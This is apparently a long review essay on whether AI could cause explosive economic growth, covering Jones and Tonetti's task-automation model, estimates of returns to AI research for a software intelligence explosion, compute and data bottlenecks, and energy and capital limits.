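The method also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it can't measure the effect of AI that invents new products or improves the next generation of AI. Low estimates from this method are therefore evidence about AI as a tool for office work, but very weak evidence about an explosion that starts in research.

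### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much automation has contributed to growth since 1950. In their model, a person or a machine can do any task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour vary widely, but average 0.3 in one review of published studies. The elasticity between tasks should, if anything, be lower, because the capital-labour estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks.

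Replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first in this model. Firms make the switch at the point where the machine costs exactly as much as the worker. The gain comes in later years, because the machine keeps getting better faster than a worker would have. This leads to an equation for productivity growth:

TFP growth = b + α × m,

where α is capital's share of income and m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The remaining term, b, combines people's own improvement with every other source of TFP growth. For American private businesses from 1950 to 2023, TFP growth was 1.2% a year and α averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti put m at 3.6 percentage points a year or more and b at −0.1% or less. In other words, nearly all productivity growth came from machines improving faster than people.

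To separate b from m, Jones and Tonetti start from the productivity of labour, which grew by 2.3% a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Part of this growth came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this effect adds x/(1 − σ) to the annual growth of labour's productivity. Jones and Tonetti estimate x at 1.7%, so concentration accounts for growth of 2.4% a year. The remainder, about −0.1% a year, is the estimated contribution of people getting better at their tasks.

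For this step, Jones and Tonetti assume that the next tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that people keep. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, which suggests that tasks taking people a lot of time tend to be easy for machines. The assumption is plausible, but if newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average, the concentration effect would be half as large.

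Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the automation rate. They asked it to list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and that people could do in principle. They asked how far each task had been automated at different dates, and averaged the answers. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. Their robustness checks show that if the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and nearly all past TFP growth could have come from other sources. ChatGPT may well have overstated the rate, because its list includes only tasks that existed in 1950 and so leaves out newer human work such as programming. Jones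 and Tonetti treat new methods as new ways of doing old tasks, but writing software is hard to describe that way.

With the original estimate, they calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth. TFP would have risen by about 12% by 2023, instead of the actual 140%. As machines got better at the same tasks, the products of those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered.

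The lost growth was about one percentage point a year. Income per person grew by roughly 2% a year, so by this measure automation accounts for around half of growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, gives the same figure.

The comparison suggests that growth did not explode, despite a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s, because cheaper computation matters most when it lets machines do something new. But the comparison doesn't fully describe a world without new automation, since engineers would presumably have worked on different inventions.

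### Two futures from the same model

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, which improves machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and funds more research. Jones and Tonetti set β to 3, so new ideas get harder to find at nearly the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured for the whole economy.

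In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

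The numbers have changed as the work has progressed. The last column comes from slides that Jones presented in May.

| Result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth lost without new automation since 1950 | Essentially all | 87% | |
| Extra income by 2060, historical pattern | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040, computer-industry pattern | | Almost 10% | 13% |

The changes alter the historical pattern only modestly, and growth accelerates slowly in every version. The faster simulation is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast, because its growth rate starts at 4.2% a year, while American output per hour grew by only 2.4% in the year to September 2026.

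Both simulations also depend on what happens to the last human tasks. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If machines can take over every task at a finite cost, growth explodes. In a third case, between these two, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Under the historical pattern, the three paths look almost the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from the statistics of the coming decades which one the economy was on.

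In the middle case, long-run growth depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce one another. With population growing by 1% a year, output eventually grows by

1% × Φ / (1 − Φ),

and growth explodes if Φ reaches one. They calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the historical pattern and about 2 for the computer industry. A Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, just short of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity. At 0.9 the figure would be 9%.

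Under the paper's approximate formula for Φ, an increase in the automation rate from 1.7% to 1.75% a year would raise Φ above one. No measurement based on ChatGPT's answers is that precise, so we can't tell from the model whether growth will eventually explode. The model's prediction that growth will change little for decades is more reliable, but only while automation continues at about its historical pace.

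### Objections to a slow acceleration

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu complained that many people who argued against explosive growth named a bottleneck without calculating how much growth it still allowed. Jones and Tonetti have since supplied such numbers, and recent critics object to the ones they chose.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a growth economist would have recognized every part of the model ten years ago. One of his objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, companies have a strong reason to work on a weak link, because an invention would be most valuable there. They can earn more by removing the weak link as everything else becomes more plentiful.

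Farboodi and colleagues' model of automation through data shows how this could work. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, investment flows towards those where machines have the least data and perform worst. Machines keep improving at newly automated tasks about as fast as at the others, and automation never stops advancing. But strong incentives don't guarantee success. Car companies have had a strong incentive to automate driving, yet Jones points out that the work has taken more than 20 years since self-driving cars completed a desert race organized by the American military in 2005.

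Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, meaning AI systems that can multiply much faster than people. This may change less than he expects, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they have learned, and investment can produce more of these machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that machines can't yet do, or if they were much cheaper to build than other machines.

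His point about people using AI is more serious. In Jones and Tonetti's model, better computers don't improve a person's performance at a purely human task. But if AI helps a nurse or negotiator do the job better, the weak link gets stronger without being automated. Each extra percentage point of yearly improvement in the remaining human tasks would add about a percentage point to growth. AI would have to help people improve extremely quickly to produce explosive growth this way, but 3% or 4% a year would already be well above the historical rate.

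The disagreement is largest over physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a confused patient with dementia, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth depends on. It argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect.

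As the post argues, data from before 2023 are weak evidence about today's AI, but 2030 looks too early for robots. The post assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, and that the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Current robots often fail at simple household tasks. They would have to improve very quickly to rewire buildings reliably within four years, and companies would then need to manufacture them in enormous numbers.

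The gulf between economists and people who work in AI may be narrower than Coey suggests. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5% by 2030, while official and private forecasts are typically 2.0%. These respondents also expected substantial advances in AI. Most people in the industry apparently don't expect better AI to produce explosive growth within a few years, although some prominent leaders do.

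### How fast automation would have to advance

Jones and Tonetti's equations show what would have to be true for their critics to be right. If labour's share of income stays constant, output per worker grows by about x/(1 − σ) a year, plus any improvement in people's own work. People now do about 19% of tasks, by ChatGPT's measure. The table shows how long machines would take to reduce that 19% to 5%, and how fast output per worker would grow in the meantime, with σ at 0.3.

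| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Years to go from 19% to 5% | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 79 | 2.5% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 32 | 6% |
| 10% | 13 | 15% |
| 20% | 7 | 33% |

In every row, output per worker rises almost sevenfold, even if people must do the last 5% of tasks forever. Permanent weak links therefore don't rule out a period of explosive growth. For growth to pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, machines would have to take over about 13% of the remaining human tasks each year, halving the number roughly every five years. The calculation assumes companies could build machines fast enough to keep up. If they couldn't, capital would become the scarce input and growth would be slower.

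The pace of automation matters more here than the exact value of σ. At the historical pace, raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 increases growth only from 2.1% to 3.4%. Automating at the computer industry's pace raises growth to about 5% even when σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model almost entirely to the low elasticity, which the post gives as 0.2 for a later version of the model. That seems wrong, but correcting it strengthens the post's larger argument that the timing of automation matters most.

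Bottlenecks could also stop the feedback within research, before it reaches the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive how fast automation must advance to prevent this. The reasoning is easiest to follow for a single field with a fixed number of human researchers and a σ of 0.5 between research tasks.

For computer chips, β is 0.2. Each doubling of chip technology makes further progress 15% harder, so research effort must rise by more than 15% per doubling for progress to speed up. Once machines do their own tasks almost for free, improving them further adds little to that effort. But if they take over 7% of the remaining human tasks, researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises total effort by 15%. Chip progress therefore accelerates if each doubling lets machines take over more than 7% of the tasks people still do.

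The requirement is much higher in other fields. Machines would have to take over 29% of the remaining human tasks with each doubling for software, where β is about 1, and 66% for general research, where β is 3.1. Meeting these conditions isn't enough, because explosive growth also requires the condition that applies without bottlenecks.

The figure for chips doesn't look impossible. By ChatGPT's estimates, machines took over about 8% of the remaining human tasks in the computer industry every two years, roughly the time transistor density took to double. But these estimates cover manufacturing as well as research. And if chip research was automating that fast, the true β is higher than 0.2, which raises the required pace.

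### What remains in dispute

Both sides can accept all of this mathematics. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth explodes if machines can do every task at a finite cost, and their critics agree that infinite productivity in a small part of the economy adds little to total output. They disagree about how quickly the number of tasks that require humans will fall and whether growth depends on the ones that remain.

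The second question is partly about the form of the model. Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so professional sport can hold back output just as electrical work can. In Restrepo's terms, some of those tasks would be accessory, so growth would not depend on them. If most work that resists automation is accessory, a permanent weak link would slow growth much less than the simulations suggest. Care for the elderly is hard to classify, because people might spend a growing share of their income on it even if factories and laboratories could run without it.

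On the first question, the evidence so far favours Jones and Tonetti. American output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019. With σ at 0.3 and no improvement in people's own work, this corresponds to an automation rate of about 1.6% a year, the same as in the past. An automation rate of 5% would have produced growth of about 7%, which would be hard to miss in the statistics. But the statistics reflect only the tasks that firms have automated, and AI may already be able to do many more.

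## Whether software progress alone could run away on fixed hardware

Machines are taking over human tasks much faster in AI research than in the economy as a whole. If they took over all AI research, AI progress might speed itself up without new chips, because better software lets existing chips do more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* supposes that hardware stops growing once AI can do all AI research, and argues that software progress could still plausibly keep accelerating.

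A feedback loop through software could run much faster than one through hardware. Better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. But as Chan and colleagues point out, a developer can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately. Software here includes algorithms, training data, code and the way a company organizes its research.

### The condition on r

The research equation needs one addition for this case:

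growth rate of A = c × S^λ / A^β.

A is now software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computation yields, and S is research effort. The new exponent, λ, measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is one, but less than doubles it if λ is below one, because researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

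Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A also doubles S, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. That multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β. Progress therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or

r = λ/β > 1.

Suppose r is 2 and researchers never duplicate work. Doubling the total research done so far makes software four times as efficient, which quadruples the number of AI researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If r is one half, the same doubling makes software only 41% more efficient, and the next doubling takes 41% longer. Physical limits must eventually push r below one, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

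Chan and colleagues note that software progress often makes systems more capable instead of cheaper to run. The condition then holds only if capability raises effective research effort in the same proportion. The effect could be larger, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI by comparing research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71.

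Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Language models rely on residual connections, a design feature that drew heavily on computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves out that work. The growth of computing hardware is a more serious problem for a forecast that assumes fixed hardware. Some software improvements help only very large models, so part of the apparent return to research may have come from having more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to make the estimates of r too high.

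They nevertheless calculate what the estimates would imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The first takes about four and a half months, which is roughly today's pace. After nine doublings and 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The smooth version of the same equation, which lets progress accelerate during the first doubling too, reaches that speed in 15 months. Both results assume that r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

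A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas most models assume that λ is at most one. With the same r but a λ of one, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The high value also gives absurd results for large changes. If full automation raised the research workforce from thousands to millions, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster. Chan and colleagues avoid this by starting from today's pace. Ho and Whitfill warn that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, although some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to finish.

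The 17-month figure is therefore best read as an illustration of how strong the loop could be if r is well above one. The estimates make such a value plausible, but two of the three intervals also include values at which progress would slow down.

### Two conditions when people still do some of the research

Full automation is a strong assumption, and Tadepalli (2026) does not make it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He objects that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides AI research into tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. It distinguishes progress in capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computation.

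An explosion on fixed hardware requires both the efficiency and the capability of AI to improve fast enough, with the return to each kind of progress above one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit growth. Capability gains alone would spread the same total amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, a continuously compounded rate of 0.86. Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency's growth rate, giving half the weight to the first and a sixth to each of the others.

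| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | Return if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on a model's size | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The weighted average rate is 0.92, which divided by 0.86 gives a return of 1.07. Leaving out the last row would raise the return to 1.26. That row matters because it excludes gains that appear only as models grow, and fixed hardware would stop training compute from growing. If that row were the right measure, software progress would be far too slow to run away.

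Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He estimates, from the time people needed for METR's test tasks, that each doubling of the horizon brings 60% of the remaining human work within AI's reach. These figures imply that software alone lets AI take over about 61% of the remaining human work each time cumulative research effort doubles. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, 24% would be enough for software progress to run away on fixed hardware. In terms of growth rates, capability is improving at 3.45 times the required rate.

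This result is less secure than it looks because the 60% comes from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks above one hour would cut the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. The longest task with a measured time took 18.5 hours, so the data contain nothing like a months-long research project. Test designers also choose how many long tasks to include, and their choice may not match how researchers spend their time.

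Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published studies and the model leaves out the computation that experiments need. The draws are more useful for showing how much depends on the rate of efficiency progress, which accounts for 45% of the uncertainty. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fastest fifth.

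### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already improves research enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, each additional point is associated with about 15% more training compute, and they assume that 15% better algorithms would have the same effect. They set the return to research at one, meaning that 15% better algorithms require 15% more research effort, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Progress therefore speeds up by itself only if each extra point of capability raises research productivity by more than 15%.

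The observed figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Growth of 9% a point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points, but reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would imply 2% to 4% a point.

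An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, though. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by only 3%, each of the last eight would have to add 15% to produce the same fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold also depends on the return to research. If that return were 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the required gain would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the observed 9% would be enough. If the return were 0.8, the required gain would rise to 19%.

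These results are compatible with Tadepalli's because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that a 1% improvement in algorithms now raises research effort by a little under 0.6%. On fixed hardware, full automation would raise that to 1%, because the same chips could run 1% more AI researchers, and the condition would again be that r exceeds one. Tadepalli's returns describe what happens as AI approaches that point. A loop can be too weak to sustain itself while people still do much of the work and become strong enough later. The two papers' estimates of the return to research, 1 and 1.07, are also nearly the same, and both are too close to the critical value to show whether software progress would run away.

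A company's research spending could show how close it is to the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply one more point of capability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. The extra point raises total research effort by that percentage times the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, so that share would have to be at least half for a company to reach the threshold. No company publishes it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not give the share itself.

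### Compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. On fixed hardware, a thousand times as many AI researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experimental compute.

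Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for each case.

| σ between labour and compute | Condition for an explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|
| Above one | r is above one |
| Exactly one | r × labour's share of research spending is above one |
| Below one | A fixed number of human researchers could already make progress accelerate |

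They consider the last condition fairly implausible, and the middle one is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, leaving a third for labour. Accounting for this split lowers their estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so progress would slow down.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which would mean that careful thought could largely replace experiments.

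But leading models also grew over this period, and useful experiments may need to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, counting how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

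Neither estimate is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed that it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate depends on how the number of large experiments changed, but this assumption fixes that number in advance. The first estimate falls to 0.89, on the other side of the critical value, if compute prices are calculated another way.

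The disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in large models by testing small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and could get better at it. Forethought adds that better algorithms have already made experiments and training runs more efficient. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. If that holds generally, AI researchers on fixed hardware would keep finding improvements, but mostly the less valuable ones.

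Even a σ below one would allow a burst of progress before compute became the limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson, gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers makes software progress about 30 times faster. The table extends this to other values, assuming the pace of progress is proportional to research effort.

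| σ | Maximum speed-up if compute is half of research spending | If compute is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.83 (Davidson's example) | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times | 38 times |

A speed-up of 32 times would not last, because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort has stopped growing. If β is one, progress would return to its original pace once software had become 32 times as efficient. That would take about six months, compared with almost two years at today's pace. This would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense of a rapid acceleration.

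### Data and long training runs

Better algorithms may also need data that AI researchers can't easily produce. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly replaced such text by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeeded. This method suits AI research well, because an AI agent can change a training program and measure the result. It suits biology less, because feedback is slower and more expensive. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit what the resulting systems can do than to stop the loop. But some ways of improving data, such as filtering poor text out of a training set, help a great deal the first time and much less after that.

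Training also takes time, and the longest runs last three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software efficiency eventually doubles about every two weeks. At that rate, methods would improve roughly a hundredfold during a three-month run, so each new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Developers could improve existing models instead, or use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A tenfold gain could cut a three-month run to nine days, but the developer couldn't also use that gain to train a more capable model.

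*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that each round of software improvement will probably still take some minimum time. In the path it considers plausible, progress first accelerates as machines replace people and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth settles at a steady but very high rate before leveling off near some limit. Growth could be extremely fast even without a blow-up. If each round took three months and made software four times as efficient, efficiency would rise 256-fold in a year.

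### Progress confined to narrow abilities

The loop requires only the abilities that improve AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. They show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone, and think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems, and much of AI research consists of improving a measurable score. Managing a hospital is not that kind of task, and there may be little data from which to learn it.

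A loop this narrow might also run out of things to improve. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that process free would only double overall efficiency. Some processes are also close to their limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the next bottleneck. AI will probably help first where results take little compute to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and later with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

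Progress on narrow tasks could spread to other tasks. For example, an AI system that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. But a runaway measure isn't evidence that this has happened. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works before making a mistake, which goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes, even if it can do only one simple kind of task. Similarly, a system with an infinite time horizon on METR's tests would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

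### What faster software would mean for output

Software progress could accelerate without speeding up economic growth. If only narrow capabilities improved, the main products might be better AI research tools and solutions to problems in mathematics, neither of which would quickly add much to GDP. Even broad improvements have so far had little measurable effect on most companies. In a survey of over 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

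If the gains extended to broad capabilities, software could remove some obstacles to automation very quickly. The nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' example would make software 512 times as efficient. By Bara's estimates, the computation for an hour of a robot's work costs at most $2,350. The efficiency gain would cut that to at most about $4.60, so the cost of computation would hardly ever be a reason to employ a person instead. But somebody would still have to build the robots. Chan and colleagues add that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains and regulators have to approve the results.

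The assumption of fixed hardware would probably fail before faster software progress affected national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a single company's revenue can finance more chips and data long before AI changes GDP, and that this is already happening. A company whose software was rapidly improving would have more reason to buy chips, because each chip would do more valuable work. An acceleration too weak to sustain itself through software alone could therefore continue with investment, but it would then depend on how fast other companies could supply the hardware.

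## Energy, investment and adoption as limits on the pace of growth

More chips require more factories to make them and more power stations to run them. Some physical limits cap how large output could become, while others cap how quickly it can grow. An economy could be a thousandth of its maximum physical size and still be unable to double in three years.

### Energy per computation

Nordhaus considered the objection that endless growth would violate the laws of physics because every process needs some energy. He replied that people can cut the energy and materials used per unit of output, potentially as fast as output rises, citing computers as an example. ENIAC, a 1940s American computer, drew about 150 kilowatts, which he converts to 55 joules per operation. A desktop computer in 2017 drew about 75 watts and performed 10 trillion operations a second, so the energy per operation had fallen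 by a factor of roughly 10 trillion.

His desktop looks too efficient, at 133 billion operations per joule. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) gives a record of 40 billion for a complete system, including cooling. Even after correcting for this, the improvement is about two trillion times.

Physics sets a floor under this decline. As *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) explains, erasing one bit of information releases at least

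E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The table compares it with estimates from the same paper, from the 2021 paper on quantum technologies, and from *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026).

| Process | Energy in joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
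|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum | 3 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| Switching reliably, practical minimum | 4 × 10^−19 | 140 |
| Switching one logic gate in a real chip | 10^−17 to 10^−13 | 3,500 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10^−13 | 50 million |
| Fetching one bit from memory | 5 × 10^−12 | 1.7 billion |
| One operation, counting the whole AI accelerator | 10^−11 to 10^−10 | 3.5 to 35 billion |

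The last column exaggerates the room for improvement. One arithmetic operation erases many bits, so it could never reach the limit for a single bit. Switches that use much less than the practical minimum would flip at random because of heat. Much of the energy also goes to moving data, and better switches don't reduce that.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for a whole operation at around 10^−13 joules with today's transistor technology. Energy efficiency has historically doubled every 1.57 years, but progress is slowing as chips approach this limit. Going from 10^−11 to 10^−13 joules would be a hundredfold gain, or about ten more years at the old pace. Further gains would need new kinds of devices.

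A hundredfold gain would matter a lot for an economy of machine workers. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 10^15 operations per second for the human brain. The 2026 paper on neuromorphic computing puts modern accelerators at around 10^−12 joules per operation, lower than the table's last row, so a machine matching the brain's speed would draw between 1 and 10 kilowatts. A billion of these machines would use between 2.5% and 25% of current world energy consumption, based on Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the world total. At the floor of 10^−13 joules per operation, they would use about 0.25%.

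Computation is also the most favourable example Nordhaus could have chosen, because the energy needed to melt steel or move a lorry can't fall by a factor of a trillion.

### Room to grow on one planet

In their 2023 review of the arguments about explosive growth, revised in 2024, Erdil and Besiroglu think it very unlikely that physical limits would prevent it this century, because energy and land use are still far below those limits. They estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use. Towns and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could grow to about 67 times their current area.

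Physical limits could still end explosive growth quickly. If energy and land use rose in line with output, growth of 30% a year would fill all the habitable land in 16 years and use all the incoming solar energy in 26. At 3% a year, the land would last 142 years. Explosive growth could therefore begin on one planet, but it would need large and continuing gains in efficiency to last much longer than a generation.

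Other inputs might run short sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has accelerated about 30-fold since the agricultural era and has met one major bottleneck, when population growth slowed. From this record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of a second bottleneck before growth accelerates another tenfold. They lower this to between 10% and 33%, partly because growth in their model can explode even if doubling machines and AI workers raises output by only 60%. Since natural resources account for under 5% of income, doubling everything else should raise output by over 90%, unless land and minerals prove hard to replace.

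### What ten years of 30% growth would require

Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by about 14. In the tenth year, the economy would add more than three times its present output. If each unit of output still needed as much power, metal and factory space as today, the supply of each would have to rise about 14-fold. If people used 5% less per unit every year, supply would still have to rise about eightfold.

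The economy could not pay for 30% annual growth with today's kind of capital. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States had about $70 trillion of capital in 2019 and produced about $20 trillion a year, or $3.50 of capital for each dollar of annual output. Expanding that capital by 30% in a year would cost 105% of output, before replacing anything that wore out. If people invest a fifth of output, 30% growth requires each dollar of capital to produce at least $1.50 a year, about five times as much as now.

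Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI workers could make capital that productive. At 2023 prices, they estimate, enough hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000. If that hardware could do an average American's job and people invested a fifth of output in AI workers and other capital, the economy would grow by 30% a year with no further technological progress. The growth rate in their model is proportional to

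s / c^0.7,

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost of an AI worker. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as they assume, c is $150,000 and growth falls to 6%.

They leave out the cost of robots, although they mention that an industrial robot for spot welding costs on the order of $100,000. Adding that cost to every AI worker would cut growth to about 7%, and adding it to half of them would cut growth to about 11%. Cheaper chips help less than the original calculation suggests, because the robot would then account for most of the cost of an AI worker that needs one. Mass production could make robots much cheaper, so explosive growth by this route depends heavily on how far their price falls.

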